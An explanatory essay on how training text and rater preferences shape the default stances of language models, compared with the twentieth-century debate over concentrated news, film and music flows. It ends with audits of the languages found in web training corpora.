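# Cultural concentration and representativeness in the preference data used to train AI systems

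## How human judgements and text become a model's values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask them for recipes and computer code, but also for advice about parents, money, marriage and grief, where almost any reply takes some stance on how to live. Developers write down only some of these stances. The model learns most of them from text that people wrote for other purposes, from example answers, and from preference data, which record the answer a person or an AI judge preferred among two or more answers to the same prompt.

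Much of the text and many of the human judgements used to train AI models come from a few languages, countries and organisations. Researchers who study cultural concentration in preference data want to know how much this narrows the resulting models. There is a similar, older debate about whose films and news the world watches. Following the researchers' evidence requires a rough understanding of how training works, because a source can influence a model at several stages, and a remedy that works at one stage may do nothing at another.

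### One prompt, from web text to assistant

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the Meta study behind the preference dataset Community Alignment, begins with an imagined case in which a user types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that speaks to their faith, while others would like a secular one saying that healing takes time. Neither reply is a mistake, so which one an assistant gives depends on its training rather than on accuracy.

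Developers first train a model on text. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they gather vast numbers of examples from across the internet, clean and filter them, and spend weeks or months adjusting the model to learn their patterns. The result is a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Given the sentence about a loss, a base model might continue it as a forum post, a novel or a sermon. How often the continuation turns religious depends on how often similar passages in the training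 text did, so the training text has already affected the odds of each of the two condolences before anyone rates a response.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts, and their hired raters wrote example answers. A model can also write the examples. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) lists several popular fine-tuning datasets with synthetic answers. If nearly every example reply to a sad message has the tone of a secular counsellor, the model learns to answer such messages in that tone.

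Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, and a rater (a person who compares or scores answers) ranks them. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine answers at a time. The developers then fitted a reward model to these rankings. This second model gives any answer a single score, and the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. Because the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, about 40 contractors could supply the judgements for a system with far more users.

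Preference tuning is the last step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimisation as reshaping ranking and style within the range of behaviour that earlier training has made reachable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. For example, RLHF cannot reward the religious condolence if the fine-tuned model never writes it.

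In 2026, developers rarely run this sequence only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. They also do a great deal of training without preferences, using rewards from programs that check proofs or run code. *What Broke & Why* reports that they often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. They still use it where a program can't check the answer, as with a condolence. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published eight-stage recipe, puts RLHF last to shape open-ended quality that no program can verify.

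A model can also judge the answers, which is called AI feedback. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined most closely, three took their preference data from OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from people. AI feedback is cheap, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may pass on the judge model's biases. The judge model's own stances come from an earlier round of text and ratings, so finding out whose judgements the data reflect means examining that round too.

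### Four places where sources can narrow

The first is the text, meaning both the web text and the example answers. Religious condolences may be scarce in it. Some of that scarcity can come from choices that look technical. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford, that developers' values enter through the filters they use to define "quality". For example, a filter that favours encyclopaedic prose would remove many parish newsletters.

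A pool of raters with few religious believers will seldom pick the spiritual reply. But raters work under instructions, and Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values count. Ouyang and colleagues wrote their raters' guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so they concluded that they had aligned the model partly to their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues instead told raters to go by personal opinion alone and ignore what the company might value. The same person could rank the two condolences differently under these two sets of instructions, so one would need to know the raters' instructions as well as their nationalities.

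The influence of candidate answers on preference data is easy to overlook. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a model writes a spiritual reply one time in twenty. Four independently drawn answers will then include at least one such reply with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the rate is one in a hundred, the probability drops to about 4%. When all four replies are secular, even a pool of only devout raters can record just which one they minded least, and recruiting more of them doesn't change this. Drawing candidate answers from many models doesn't help if the models give much the same answers, a state called algorithmic monoculture. Zhang and colleagues found that the 21 models they tested were roughly in that state. Prompts also limit which preferences raters can express. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, most of whom came off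 a waiting list that had started with the company's own employees.

A model's values also depend on the rule that combines raters' choices. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a secular condolence to a religious one. A reward model that gives each answer a single number cannot represent different preferences for different people. It scores the secular reply higher, and tuning pushes the model towards that reply for everyone, including the 40 who preferred the other. The data may not show this split. To limit costs, most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, although when several raters judged the same answers, they agreed only 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that where a text particularly affects a minority group, that group's raters might get more weight, which could produce a different model from the same ratings.

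### Concentration and representativeness

Concentration and representativeness are separate properties of preference data. Concentration is the degree to which a few sources supply most of the data. Representativeness is how closely the make-up of the data matches that of a stated target population. Ratings from 3,000 French adults, sampled to match the country's age groups, regions and schooling, would represent France well, even though they all come from one country. Ratings from 60 computer science students in each of fifty countries would also come from 3,000 people, with hardly any concentration by country, but they would not represent the population of any of those countries.

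The Meta study provides a real example of this contrast, because its team recruited twice in the same five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For an opinion survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country and matched them to the national population on age, gender, education and region. For the Community Alignment dataset, a data vendor hired 3,603 raters. They were meant to match each country's generative AI users rather than all its adults, but the match was poor. In India, 69% of the raters were men, and in France, half had at least some graduate education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that they needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions and the written explanations that auditors checked were in English.

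Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and then selected subsets with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education, and they warn readers not to treat the subsets as fully representative. So although the survey and the dataset draw on the same five countries, they differ a good deal in whom they represent, and counting countries would not reveal this difference.

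### What "the values of a model" means

In this research, a model's values are the positions its answers tend to take, over many prompts, on matters where people differ. The term implies nothing about whether the model has inner convictions. When Ouyang and colleagues assessed honesty, they likewise could not compare what the model wrote with what it "believed", so they measured whether its statements were true.

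The stances often appear in ordinary replies. One of the survey prompts in the Meta study asks for help with talking to one's mother. A traditional reply recommends deference and gratitude because she is a parent. A secular-rational reply treats the conversation as a problem to solve by identifying issues and weighing solutions. Zhang and colleagues scored each model reply 1 if it leaned secular-rational, 0 if it leaned traditional and 0.5 if it did neither, then averaged the scores over the prompts. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies, and it matched the researchers' hand labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the kind of value. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not small differences between models.

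A score like this describes what the model writes by default, when the user has asked for no particular outlook, and not what it can write on request. The training text of any large model contains prayers and condolence letters from many traditions, so a user who asks for a Catholic or a Hindu reply to the message about a loss will probably get a passable one. The instruction changes which continuation is likely. Without it, the model produces whatever its training made most probable. Zhang and colleagues think the real problem with the models they tested is that the models contain the knowledge but their defaults align with only some values. Asking one model for four replies with diverse values made traditional replies far more common.

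The default reply matters even though users can ask for a different one, because they have to know what to ask for and think of doing so. Somebody who has just lost a parent and types five words gets the default. Raters also see the default if the candidate answers come from a model with no special instruction, and in that case it feeds into the next round of training.

### Charting values by country

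To say that a model leans one way, researchers need a scale and some idea of where people stand on it. Most take both from the World Values Survey, a long-running study that asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and other subjects. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel analysed a subset of its questions, including how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is ever justifiable and how proud the respondent is of their nation. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few scales behind many related answers, and found two scales that accounted for much of the difference between countries.

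One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, all of which matter less at the secular-rational end. The other scale runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values centre on economic and physical security and are associated with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise the environment, equality for women and gay people, and having a say in decisions. The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country on these two axes. The two condolences differ along the first axis but hardly at all along the second.

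WEIRD, a cruder but equally common label, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists use it for the populations that have supplied most of the subjects in their experiments, and AI researchers use it as shorthand for the people whose outlook they suspect models reflect. The five traits do not always occur together. Japan is not Western but has the other four, and an Indian rater with a graduate degree and fluent English has at least one that most people in India lack.

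Both tools make it easy to treat a country as a culture, but a country's point on the map is an average over people who may disagree sharply. When Zhang and colleagues asked people in their five countries to choose among chatbot replies to everyday prompts, the two Inglehart–Welzel scales explained little of the difference between countries, and preferences varied widely within each country. They suspect the prompts are the reason, since requests for travel tips divide countries less than questions about God do. Believers in Lyon and São Paulo may well want the same words after a death, while their next-door neighbours may want something else. Grouping raters by country would separate the two believers and put each with a neighbour who may have different preferences.

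## The dispute over cultural dominance in news, film and television

For much of the twentieth century, governments and scholars argued about whether a few countries supplied too much of the world's news and entertainment. Scholars could document fairly easily that most of the films, programmes and news reports that crossed borders came from the United States and a handful of European countries. It was harder to establish whether these imports led audiences to adopt the exporters' values or put local producers out of business. Most of the good evidence on these effects came after the diplomatic dispute had ended.

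### Free flow and cultural imperialism

After the Second World War, the United States made the "free flow of information" a principle of its foreign policy, meaning that news, films and broadcasts should cross borders without government interference. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a version of this principle, the right to seek, receive and impart information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". John Foster Dulles, one of the main American architects of the Cold War, said that if he could have only one point in foreign policy, it would be the free flow of information. Nordenstreng, in *Free Flow Doctrine in Global Media Policy*, takes the remark as a reminder that media policy was already high politics during the Cold War.

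The principle of free flow also benefited American exporters. According to *Free Flow of Information* (2008), people often used the phrase without distinguishing a democratic principle from a trade policy. The democratic principle protects a listener in Warsaw who wants to hear a foreign broadcast, while the trade policy protects a studio that wants to sell films in Paris without a quota. One can support either without the other. Not long before, Americans had themselves complained about the concentrated foreign supply of news. Until the 1930s, a cartel of European news agencies, led by Reuters in London and Havas in Paris, divided the world into exclusive territories. The Associated Press, an American agency, objected that foreigners learned about America only what the cartel chose to send them.

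The American media scholar Herbert Schiller thought the doctrine and the exports were connected. Schiller (1986), in *La diplomacia de la dominacion cultural y la libre circulacion*, observed that the doctrine had spread in roughly the same years as American supremacy, and denied that this was a coincidence. Since the late 1960s he had been developing the thesis now known as cultural imperialism. In his account, companies and governments in powerful countries draw the elites of weaker countries into copying their institutions, and values follow the institutions. For example, a country that pays for television through advertising soon has stations that need large audiences with money to spend, and cheap American serials attract such audiences well. On this view, the serial is only one part of a system, so replacing it with a local imitation would change little.

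The thesis had a large following in Latin America. *The MacBride Report legacy and media democracy today*, an essay published by WACC, a Christian organisation that campaigns for communication rights, describes a communications degree in Bogotá around 1980. Some lecturers trained students to work for transnational media companies, while others taught *How to Read Donald Duck*, the 1971 book in which Ariel Dorfman and Armand Mattelart attacked the politics of Disney comics. Much international research of the time shared a weakness with that book. It examined media companies and their messages but assumed that audiences would absorb those messages.

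The best-known figures came from two researchers in Finland, Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis. UNESCO asked them in 1973 to study the flow of television programmes between countries, according to *Flujo internacional de programas de television*, an interview with Varis in Chasqui. UNESCO published their inventory as *Television Traffic: A One-Way Street?* (1974), which covered what television stations showed, how much of it came from abroad, and how networks sold and exchanged programmes. In Guatemala, an extreme case, 84% of prime-time programming in 1973 came from abroad, and three quarters of that came from the United States. When Varis repeated the count for 1983, the United States supplied 77% of imported hours in Latin America, 70% in Canada, 47% in sub-Saharan Africa and 44% in Western Europe.

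These percentages are easy to misread. If a country imports a tenth of its television schedule, a 44% share of those imports is only about one hour in 23 of everything it broadcasts. The counts also measure hours of programming, not viewing, so a detective series shown at two in the morning counts as much as one shown at eight in the evening. They show that the international trade in programmes was lopsided, which almost nobody disputed, but they can't show what people watched or how it affected them.

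### From a new information order to the 2005 convention

Satellites made the matter urgent, because they might soon let foreign broadcasters beam television directly into people's homes. In 1972 the UN General Assembly voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to work out rules for such broadcasts. Many governments wanted the rules to require the receiving country's prior consent.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the two Cold War blocs and mostly former colonies, wanted much more. From the mid-1970s its members called for a New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO), which Tunisia's information minister, Mustapha Masmoudi, set out in a formal text. They alleged that four Western news agencies controlled 95% of the world's flow of information. The figure was more an accusation than a measurement, and as late as 1985 UNESCO's *International Flow of Information*,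 a review by Hamid Mowlana, called studies of the subject "far from systematic". But members also complained specifically that the agencies reported little from poor countries except coups and natural disasters. Because poor countries had hardly any direct links with one another, a newspaper in Nairobi would often get its news of Lagos through London.

UNESCO set up a commission in 1977 to study these issues. Seán MacBride, an Irish winner of the Nobel peace prize, chaired it, and its sixteen members included an American, a Soviet and the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez. The MacBride report was published in 1980 as *Many Voices, One World*. In the passages that WACC quotes, the commission found that fifteen corporations based in five countries controlled most international communications operations, and warned that such concentration might harm democracy. It suggested some limits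 on concentration, codes of conduct for transnational companies, national communication policies, and news agencies run jointly by poor countries. García Márquez and the Chilean member, Juan Somavía, objected that their colleagues glorified technological solutions, and insisted that technology is never free of values.

Western governments and newspapers saw the whole programme as a threat to press freedom, with good reason. Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s* describes a Soviet proposal at a 1975 UNESCO meeting to make states responsible for the international activities of all mass media within their jurisdiction. Governments would then have needed the power to control newspapers. If the Soviet Union had complained formally to the UN about a story in the *Washington Post*, for example, the US government would have had to act.

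Milder proposals had the same problem. Somebody has to decide what counts as "balanced" news, and UNESCO's members are governments, many of which at the time owned their country's only broadcaster and jailed reporters. A scheme to protect journalists needs an official definition of a journalist, and the office that issues a press card can also withdraw it. Requiring the receiving country's consent for satellite broadcasts lets a dictator choose what the population may watch. All these measures take customers from American exporters, but they do far more harm to dissidents in places like Prague or Santiago, who depend on foreign radio for any news the government didn't write.

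Another form of the objection is that four foreign agencies competing for subscribers are already a narrow source of news, and replacing them with one ministry would concentrate the supply further. A country's news would become more national but less varied.

Defenders of the report reply that the commission did not propose this. It opposed licensing journalists, for instance, and WACC calls the press-freedom argument a smoke screen for companies that wanted no regulation. WACC also cites Colombia, where a 1985 law gave the regulation of television to a commission of delegates from universities, unions, consumer associations, the Catholic church, parents' groups and the industry itself. Public regulation of the media therefore need not mean a government censor. The press-freedom objection seems decisive against any power to approve or punish news reports, but much weaker against film subsidies,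 limits on mergers or a news agency shared by several African countries, since none of these lets an official stop a story. The objection also does not show that the supply of news was broad.

In 1978 the United States and its allies offered to subsidize communications in poor countries through a "Marshall Plan". The offer did not satisfy those countries, which also wanted the principle of balance acknowledged. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, taking away a quarter of its funding, and Britain left in 1985. The Americans objected to UNESCO's treatment of Israel as well as to the information order, but the departures ended serious efforts to establish that order. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

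By then the argument had moved from news to culture, where rich countries had grievances too. European states had been allowed to set quotas on American films since the first world trade agreement in 1947. *Pop Internationalism*, a study of the music trade (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010), recounts how France insisted in 1993 on keeping film and television out of the new rules on free trade in services. European broadcasters must reserve most of their airtime, excluding news, sport, games and advertising, for European works. In 2005 UNESCO adopted a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which reaffirms "the sovereign rights of States" to protect and promote such diversity on their territory. The United States opposed it, and it appears weaker than the trade agreements it might conflict with. The convention gives its central right to states, so a Breton film-maker who finds French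 television too Parisian still has to persuade the French government.

### Why a large home market helps

Cultural dominance can arise without anyone planning it. A film costs about the same to make whether a thousand people see it or a billion, and showing it again costs almost nothing. The producer with the largest paying audience can therefore spend the most, and producers can reach audiences at home most easily. Economists call the advantage of having a large domestic audience home-market advantage. It depends on cultural discount, the value a film or programme loses when shown to people from another culture, who may miss the jokes, dislike subtitles or have no interest in the subject.

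Suppose that two countries have audiences worth 100 and 10, and that any programme loses 30% of its value abroad. The large country's producer can earn 100 at home and 7 abroad, for a total of 107. The small country's producer can earn 10 at home and 70 abroad, or 80 in total. Without this discount, both could earn 110, and size would give no advantage. With a 50% discount, the totals would be 105 and 60.

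A larger discount therefore widens the gap. In this example the gap equals the discount multiplied by the difference between the two audiences, so a discount of 0.3 gives a gap of 0.3 × 90 = 27, and a discount of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 90 = 45. The discount barely affects the large country's producer, who earns nearly everything at home, but it applies to most of what the small country's producer could earn. The large country's producer can then spend the extra revenue on better actors and effects. If viewers everywhere agree that the result is better, that producer's lead grows further.

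The discount also protects local work in its own market, which these totals don't show. A broadcaster in the small country might have an hour to fill, with a local drama worth 10 to its audience and an imported one worth 7. If the local drama costs 8 to make and sells only at home, the broadcaster makes a profit of 2. The imported drama has already recovered its costs elsewhere, so its owner will accept almost any fee. At a fee of 3, the broadcaster makes 4 on the import, so it buys that instead.

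Now suppose the hour is music that costs 1 to record. The local band makes a profit of 9, while the foreign band can bring in at most 7, even if its records are free. In this simple model, local work can survive a free import when the discount multiplied by the value of the home audience is larger than the cost of making the work. For the small country that product is 3, which covers the music but not the drama. For a country with an audience worth 30 it is 9, which is enough to make the drama as well. One would therefore expect small or poor countries to import expensive formats, keep making their own music, and start making their own drama as their markets grow. The model assumes that local and foreign work are of equal quality, which favors the small country.

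Economists have built more elaborate models in which trade does harm. Ferreira and Waldfogel describe one, by Francois and van Ypersele, in which people value both Hollywood films and local ones, but imports take so much of the audience that local producers can't cover their fixed costs. A tariff on foreign films can then leave people better off. In another, by Bala and Van Long, trade gradually replaces a small country's preferences with those of a large one, which is close to Schiller's thesis. But Ferreira and Waldfogel point out that the worry only matters if some countries' products drive out others', which can be tested.

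### Whose music people buy

They checked it for pop music, using singles charts from 22 countries that made up about 98% of the world's recorded-music market. The charts start in 1960 for some countries, run to 2007, and contain some 1.2 million entries. Sales figures were mostly unavailable, so they estimated sales from rank, counting a song at number five as a fifth of the number one. They gave most artists the nationality of the country where the artist made a first record or was born.

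Their benchmark was a world where everybody has the same tastes and trade costs nothing. Sales of country i's music in country j would then be Mᵢⱼ = YᵢYⱼ/Y, where Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the sizes of the two economies and Y is the size of the world economy. French music, for example, would have the same market share in every country, including France, equal to France's share of world GDP. The figures below are for 2003 to 2007. The GDP shares are shares of the 22 countries' total, and the last column gives domestic artists' share of their home market.

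| Country | Share of GDP | Share of cross-border music sales | Domestic artists' share at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.6% | 48.0% | 89.9% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 10.9% | 45.9% |
| Sweden | 0.9% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 7.7% | 31.2% |
| France | 5.7% | 1.5% | 48.1% |
| Brazil | 5.3% | 0.2% | 57.4% |
| Japan | 11.9% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Switzerland | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.6% |

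American music's share of cross-border sales was 1.2 times what the size of the American economy would predict. Sweden had 3.2 times its predicted share, Canada 2.2, Finland 2, Britain 1.9 and New Zealand 1.4. Ferreira and Waldfogel conclude that countries' shares of the music trade are roughly proportional to their GDP, and that fear of American domination is misplaced for music.

The match between countries' music shares and their GDP shares is very rough. Brazil and Japan have large economies but exported almost nothing to the other countries, although Japan's figure would be higher if the sample included its neighbours. For total sales, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish proportionality from no relation. Of the six countries that did better than the size of their economies predicts, four are mainly English-speaking, and Sweden's exporters may well sing in English, as Ferreira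 and Waldfogel acknowledge. The table is equally consistent with an advantage for the English language and no special advantage for the American economy. Still, American music made up over a quarter of imports in every country in the sample.

The evidence on home bias is stronger. Listeners preferred music from their own country by a wide margin, and the margin grew. Domestic artists' share of worldwide consumption rose from less than half in the 1980s to almost 70% in 2007. The United States and Japan, where people buy mostly domestic music, weigh heavily in this total, but the statistical model also shows the increase when it compares pairs of countries and allows for distance, shared language and the general popularity of each country's music. The model estimates that domestic music sold about seven times as much as comparable foreign music in the 1960s, three times as much in the 1970s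 and 1980s, and thirteen times as much after 2000. The argument against large-country dominance in the published version of the study, by Ferreira and Waldfogel (2013), is based on this home bias.

Domestic artists' share of national music charts fell for two decades up to 1985, but the trend then reversed. There was reason to worry in 1985, because the same artists were also filling more and more of the world's charts and a single MTV channel had recently begun to show everyone the same videos. From 1987 MTV split into regional and national channels with local programming, and Canada, France, Australia and New Zealand required radio stations to play a minimum share of domestic music.

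Ferreira and Waldfogel tried to find out which of these changes mattered. Domestic artists' share of their home market rose along with internet use, but internet use also predicted that share five years earlier, which it cannot have caused. Radio quotas did not predict earlier shares in this way. They estimate that a quota of 40%, the French level, raises domestic artists' share by about 80%. Music protected by quotas then also did better abroad, so the quotas probably did more than make listeners hear songs they disliked.

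The study is harder to use against the cultural imperialism thesis because local music kept its place in the charts partly through the kind of policy that the thesis's supporters had been asking for, which some governments adopted. The charts also identify the artist but not the genre. A French rapper counts as French even though rap is an American genre, and Schiller would have said that this supported his argument. Ferreira and Waldfogel looked for genre data but could classify only 6.5% of the French artists in the French charts. The sample excludes India, China and every African country, and the series ends just before subscription streaming became popular.

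In film, by contrast, Hollywood took 64% of cinema revenue in the fifteen countries of the European Union in 2001. This is roughly what one would expect from fixed costs, since films cost far more to make than songs. Neither Hollywood's dominance in film nor the resilience of local music extends to every medium.

### How viewers understood "Dallas"

Even when an imported programme is popular, viewers may not interpret it as its makers intended. The best-known study of this used *Dallas*, a stock example of American cultural influence in the 1980s. The serial follows a rich Texan oil family. In the study, described in *The Export of Meaning* (1990), the communication researchers Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz showed an episode to small groups of friends in living rooms and asked them to retell and discuss it. In Israel they recruited Arab citizens, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from the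 Soviet Union and members of kibbutzim. They also ran groups in Los Angeles, and in Japan, where *Dallas* had been unsuccessful.

The groups gave quite different accounts of the same hour of television. Arab and Moroccan Jewish viewers tended to retell the plot in order, as a family saga in which people act as their place in the family requires. Americans and kibbutz members talked more about the characters' psychology and how the writers had put the story together. The Soviet immigrants looked for the message and often suspected the producers of trying to manipulate them. In the episode, a wife takes her baby and leaves her husband for her former lover's home. One Arab group changed this part of the plot, agreeing among themselves that she had gone back to her father's house, where a respectable woman in that position would go.

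This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a programme's effect directly from its content. Viewers with strong expectations about family life used them to interpret the serial, sometimes in ways that contradicted what was on the screen. But the groups were small and recruited for contrast, and researchers can't learn the effects of years of viewing from one evening's conversation. Viewers who reinterpret a programme can also still be influenced by it. People who argue about whether a wife may leave her husband, and where she should go, are discussing a question the programme raised, and over time they might come to think of leaving as something that wives do.

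### Television, names and births

Economists have studied whether watching television changes behaviour by comparing places that received it at different times. If births begin to fall in each town soon after the signal arrives, and not before, television is a plausible cause.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, applied this idea to cable television in rural India. They surveyed the same people in 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable during that time. After it arrived, women reported more autonomy, and fewer people said that a husband may beat his wife or that they preferred a son to a daughter. Fertility fell too. Most of these outcomes are answers to survey questions, so some respondents may have learned from television which answers sound modern without changing what they did at home.

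Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* and found that the results depended on education and viewing habits, and that the gains in autonomy appeared specifically in households that did not own a television. Perhaps women in those households benefited as much from going out to watch with neighbours as from the programmes themselves. Jensen and Oster also did not separate programmes by content, so their study provides evidence on whether television changes village life, but little on whether foreign programmes do.

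Brazil provides better evidence on content. Between 1960 and 2000, the average number of births per woman there fell from 6.3 to 2.3, although the government had no policy of population control and for a while even banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over roughly the same period, Brazilians bought televisions and began watching *novelas*, prime-time soap operas that run for several months. One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of them. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 Globo novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had just one, although families that small were rare in Brazil.

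Globo's signal spread across Brazil over several decades. Governments granted broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo went first to places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births before and after the signal arrived, using census data from 3,475 areas, and then looked at individual women year by year. Conversable Economist's blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the estimates from their published article. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5% of the average, about as much as 1.6 more years of schooling. It accounts for roughly 7% of the decline in fertility.

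Several checks support the result. In the ten years before Globo reached an area, births there showed no sign of the later fall, and a signal in neighbouring areas had no effect. The reduction came from women aged 25 to 44, while women under 25 hardly changed their behaviour. This fits what demographers know about Brazil, where women mostly stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was also larger among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer other sources of information about how people lived elsewhere.

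Television could have had this effect without anyone copying a character, for instance by giving couples something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the novelas themselves influenced viewers. In areas with the signal, the twenty most popular names for newborns had a 33% chance of including the name of a leading novela character from the same year, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. Births also fell more in years after a novela whose heroine rose in society, and more among women close in age to the heroine. The heroines' ages and social fortunes changed back and forth from year to year, so a steady downward trend in births can't easily explain the pattern.

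La Ferrara and colleagues also looked at a rival network, SBT, which began in 1980 and relied on soap operas and other shows from Mexico and the United States. Its arrival had no significant effect on fertility, even in areas that Globo had not yet reached. They suggest that viewers identified more easily with Brazilian characters who lived in familiar places and celebrated the same holidays. The evidence for this attractive explanation is thin. SBT came later and had a smaller audience, so an effect would have been harder to detect, and its programmes may have portrayed families differently. The researchers call this part of their analysis suggestive, and the abstract of the published article, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), relies on names and novela content instead.

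Imported programmes can also change some behaviour. Ferreira and Waldfogel cite a study by Disdier, Head and Mayer, who found that after foreign television arrived in France, parents turned away from traditional saints' names such as Sébastien and towards names like Dylan and Brenda. Naming a child is a smaller decision than how many children to have, but parents still take care over it. The Brazilian evidence therefore doesn't rule out foreign influence. Viewers probably respond most to characters whose lives they can imagine having, and local producers are usually better at creating them.

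These studies support the cultural imperialism thesis's claim that programmes can change norms, even norms about family life. They give less support to its claim that concentrated foreign supply displaces local culture. Domestic music gained ground as foreign music became easier to get, and Brazil, with its large domestic audience, could spend about fifteen times as much on an episode as Mexico's leading producer did. Hollywood's share of European cinemas shows that displacement can still happen where production is expensive.

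Brazil also shows why counting imports was a poor way to detect narrow influence. Nordenstreng and Varis's method would have counted every hour of the novelas as national programming, because they were made in Brazil. But the military government had favoured the network that made them, and the network had learned its marketing from the American company Time-Life. The writers, several of whom had been in political trouble with the regime, used the plots to criticise religious tradition and machismo and to portray independent women. In the terms used for preference data, this supply was highly concentrated and far from representative of Brazilian families.

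## Whose text and whose ratings the training data contain

The nearest equivalent in AI to Nordenstreng and Varis's television inventory is a dataset audit. Auditors count the languages of the texts, or the countries, ages and schooling of the raters. Good recent figures exist for web text, but the most detailed figures large developers have published on ratings date from 2022, because these companies have since disclosed less about their raters.

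### The languages of web text

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers free copies of them. Many training corpora, including part of GPT-3's, start from this archive. English is by far its largest language. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) puts English at 45.1% of the archive's records and Chinese at 5.2%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives 42.1% and 5.6%. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented, and in December 2024 it launched a project inviting speakers of other languages to help.

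It is less clear whether Common Crawl has too much English compared with the web, because estimates of the web's languages differ widely. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Part of the gap arises because W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, and a single site, such as a hotel's, may have the same pages in seven languages. OBDILCI's figure for Chinese also depends on which sites it includes, and falls to 2.8% for the million most visited. If OBDILCI is right about the whole web, English's share of Common Crawl is about twice its share of the web, but if W3Techs is closer, the two shares are roughly equal.

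The geographic origin of web text is harder to audit than its language. Common Crawl sorts pages by domain ending, such as .ke for Kenya, and by this method 0.6% of its 2026 pages come from Africa and 29.7% from Europe. But 45% of its pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which anyone can use. Many Nigerian newspapers use .com, for example, so the African figure is a minimum.

Some recent open corpora include much more non-English text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), from a European academic consortium, has about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), close to half of them not in English. FineWeb2 excludes English. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model trained on FineWeb2, 13.3% of the corpus's documents are in Russian, 12.7% in Mandarin and 9.4% in German. Czech, with roughly ten million speakers, has more documents than Standard Arabic.

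All these comparisons depend on the unit of measurement. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 1.4 times as many documents for Russian as for German but 3.9 times as much disk space, largely because computers normally store a Cyrillic letter in two bytes and most Latin letters in one. Measuring in bytes would therefore greatly exaggerate the Russian share.

Among the large companies, Meta was unusually open for a while about the languages in its training data. In 2023 it published a table showing that Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese, with another 8.4% unidentified and partly computer code. For Llama 3, in 2024, it gave a single figure of 8% for all "multilingual" text. For Llama 4, in 2025, it disclosed only that the data contained ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3's. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of text that Meta identified as neither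 English nor code quadrupled, but the amount grew about thirtyfold, from roughly 40 billion tokens to 1.2 trillion, because the total training data also grew, from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion.

### Two measures

The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The ratios in the table are calculated from Wilson and colleagues' figures, with everyone who speaks each language as the target population.

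| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of world's speakers | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
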